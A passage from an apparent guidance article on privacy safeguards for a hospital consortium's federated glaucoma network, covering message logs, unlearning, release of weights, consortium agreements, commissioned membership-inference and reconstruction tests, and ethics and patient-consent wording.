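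### Logs and stored messages

The hospitals need records to investigate a suspected leak, but an attacker would also want any stored updates. The server could delete each update after adding it to the total and keep only the sender, time, software version and fingerprint. Each hospital would keep full copies of its own messages for an agreed period. An investigator could then confirm what a hospital had sent without the server storing everyone's updates.

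Because patients or hospitals may withdraw, Ellrott's team advise planning for "federated unlearning" (removing a patient's or hospital's influence from a trained network) and testing that an earlier version can be restored. The server should therefore keep the averaged network from selected rounds. Some unlearning methods use individual updates, which the hospitals would have to supply from their own archives.

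The agreement should also cover messages other than model updates, including error reports and sample outputs. Tölle and colleagues compared the positions of anatomical points that staff had marked on the scans, and found that someone had swapped two labels. They describe the check as disclosing no patient information. The positions reveal far less than a scan, but they come from individual patients, and a contract about "model updates" would not cover them.

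### Releasing and owning the finished network

The hospitals should decide before training who will receive the finished network, because nobody can recall it after publication. They could share it only among themselves, let outsiders submit photographs to it through a monitored service, or publish its weights. A monitored service still allows membership attacks but lets the hospitals limit queries and notice suspicious ones.

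Tölle's team published their final weights for other researchers to use. They acknowledged that someone might attack the weights, but argued that large datasets, measures against overfitting and knowledge distillation reduced the risk. In knowledge distillation, a new network learns from the predictions of earlier ones. The team's new network still trained on the hospitals' scans, and its last layers also trained on the doctors' annotations, so distillation did not prevent its exposure to patient data. The team did not report testing the released network against attacks.

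With split learning, the hospitals also need a right to the server's layers, so that they can keep using the network without the server.

Ellrott and colleagues recommend a written federation agreement that covers legal roles, access to code and models, intellectual property, incident reports and the withdrawal of patients or whole hospitals. They also ask what rights and duties remain when a site leaves. In this consortium, a departing hospital could keep the last version of the network it helped train. The others could keep using that version but would have to delete the hospital's stored messages. The agreement should also specify who may sell the network and forbid anyone from training a substitute for another party's layers.

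A clause against identifying patients is also worth having, but it must make an exception for approved attack tests. Otherwise the people testing the consortium's protections would breach the contract.

### What working networks disclose

Published studies often report little protection beyond keeping the records in place. *A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches*, which covers studies predicting mental health risks, found that most used no formal privacy mechanism other than federated learning. A few added differential privacy or encrypted their updates, and none used secure aggregation. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* found that only 16 of 38 studies explicitly discussed governance, and nine of those 16 mentioned ethical review. A University of Queensland article, *New research reveals critical governance gaps in healthcare's AI revolution* (2025), describes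 a separate review of 39 studies, which concluded that the field lacks comprehensive governance frameworks.

Canada's Digital Health & Discovery Platform, led by the Terry Fox Research Institute, is more open about the remaining risk. Its October 2026 account, *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action*, states that a federated design alone cannot guarantee privacy and that even summary information or AI models could reveal sensitive details. A central hub receives table names, record counts and date ranges so researchers can find suitable data, but they need approval from each hospital to analyse it. Automated tools also look for names, health numbers and dates of birth. These controls limit who may use the data and for what, but a hospital would still have to examine the updates that training produces.

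In September 2026, ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform* described tests of the DataTools4Heart platform with real clinical data at seven hospitals. The project says its tools follow "privacy-by-design principles", but that phrase leaves unclear whether the server can read a hospital's updates. Some networks buy governance tools. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* describes a three-site network that added software from the company Apheris to manage collaboration between institutions.

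Hospitals have also tried differential privacy for simpler calculations. In *Federated Analysis With Differential Privacy in Oncology Research*, centres in Toulouse, Reims and Foch used it to compare lung cancer care before and after the first wave of COVID-19. The study shows that hospitals can run the method on real records, but it computed statistics across the hospitals without training a network, so it doesn't show how much the method would impair the glaucoma network.

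### Commissioning an attack test

Several groups now recommend attack tests. Ellrott and colleagues advise consortia to try to reconstruct protected information themselves and to repeat security checks regularly. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026) suggests that regulators develop formal audits, including reconstruction tests, for systems that need approval for clinical use. Bottomly's team proposes using simulations to test high-risk projects before training, but calls this the most challenging part of the assessment.

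The hospitals should hire the testers and receive the full report, because the researcher has an interest in the result. A test could run like this:

1. Each hospital leaves a random fifth of its patients out of a trial run.
2. The testers receive whatever the server's operator would have, including the network's design, the weights and every message.
3. They also receive public retinal photographs and, in a separate test, the researcher's 200 pilot photographs.
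4. Inside each hospital, they get a shuffled list of patients who were and were not in the trial run, and try to tell them apart. They also try to reconstruct photographs and infer diagnoses from the messages.
5. Someone at the hospital who holds the answers scores the results.

The two groups of patients must come from the same hospital, or the attack might succeed only because their images came from different cameras. The testers should repeat the exercise with one hospital secretly helping the server, and report the smallest hospital's results separately. They can solve most of the technical problems using public photographs before they use patient data.

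The 2025 NIST exercise that de Carvalho Bertoli entered is a useful example of how to test privacy protection. NIST gave attackers some records that might have been in the training data and others that definitely were not, then scored their guesses on 73 further records without revealing the answers. It used three levels of privacy protection, so the results showed the level at which attacks stopped working. The attackers' data was messy. For the one client whose true list they had, only 13 of the 23 possible training records had been used. De Carvalho Bertoli's attack still ranked first against the unprotected networks and those with an epsilon of 200.

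The hospitals should give their own testers more access than NIST did, because the server in plain federated learning has the model's weights as well as its predictions. NIST's attackers also had too few suitable records to train the reference networks that the strongest membership attacks need.

### Reading a failed attack

A failed attack is useful evidence only if the same attack works where it is expected to. The testers should first run it on an unprotected update computed from a single photograph, using a network that earlier work has shown to be vulnerable. If it fails there too, the attack may be faulty.

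Rounding errors can make a network look safer than it is. When Valadi and colleagues tested a small object detector, the quantity their attack tries to reduce varied by only about one part in ten billion. The attack failed at the usual numerical precision, which is too coarse to register such small differences, so it needed double precision. They also switched off dropout, a training method that randomly ignores some neurons, because earlier work had shown that attackers can often infer which neurons it ignored.

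The testers should then use the Valadi team's interpolation test to check whether the update lacks the information or the search failed to find it. If the gradient consistently favours the real photograph even though the attack failed, a better search might succeed.

A failed attack is also weaker evidence of privacy when few patients are tested. If an attack identifies none of 100 randomly chosen patients, the true identification rate could still be as high as about 3% (with 95% confidence), or about 240 people at the hospital with 8,000 patients. The hospitals should therefore also test the patients most likely to be exposed, such as those with rare conditions, and report those results separately from the random sample.

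A report should also name the attackers it left out, such as a malicious server or one with a generative model. The hospitals should repeat the test after any major change to the network, the batch size or the list of members, and when researchers publish a substantially better attack.

### Impact assessment, ethics application and patient information

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk for people, and large-scale use of health data normally qualifies. Jacquemin describes the assessment as a way to identify the remaining risks, record the safeguards and clarify who is responsible.

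For this consortium, the assessment should list every kind of message, the smallest number of patients whose records contribute to it, who receives it, what the recipient already knows and when the recipient deletes the message. It should also include the attack results for each hospital and explain the choice of epsilon, why the hospitals preferred this arrangement to a secure research environment, and what they will do if a later test attack succeeds.

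Removing names should not be enough to qualify a project for expedited review. Bottomly and colleagues give the example of a project with de-identified clinical data and a simple research model, which counts as low risk and gets an expedited review. That is reasonable for their example, but a committee that applied the same reasoning to the glaucoma network could overlook what photographs reveal without names. For high-risk data and a high-risk model, the framework requires homomorphic encryption, differential privacy or both. The two methods guard against different attackers, so the hospitals need a reason for leaving either one out.

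The ethics application should describe the messages as disclosures that might reveal something about patients. In the German study, the review boards allowed the hospitals to use past scans without patients' consent because no data would be disclosed to any participant. The scans stayed in place, but the hospitals sent updates to Heidelberg, and the team later released the network publicly. The risk to most patients was probably small, and a board might well have waived consent anyway. But a board should know what leaves each hospital and who will receive the finished network before it decides.

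Where a study asks for consent, Ellrott and colleagues recommend explaining federated learning, including its risks, in plain language. "Your data never leave the hospital" is true of the photographs but leaves out what the server can learn from the updates. The hospitals could tell patients this instead:

> Your photographs will stay at this hospital. Our computers will use them to help train a program that looks for glaucoma, and will send the results of their calculations to a server that [organisation] runs. Someone with specialist skills might be able to learn something about you from those results or from the finished program, such as that you were a patient here. We have taken these steps to reduce the risk: [steps]. An independent team tested these steps in [month], and you can ask us for a summary. If you withdraw, we will stop using your photographs, but we may not be able to remove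 everything the program has already learned from them.
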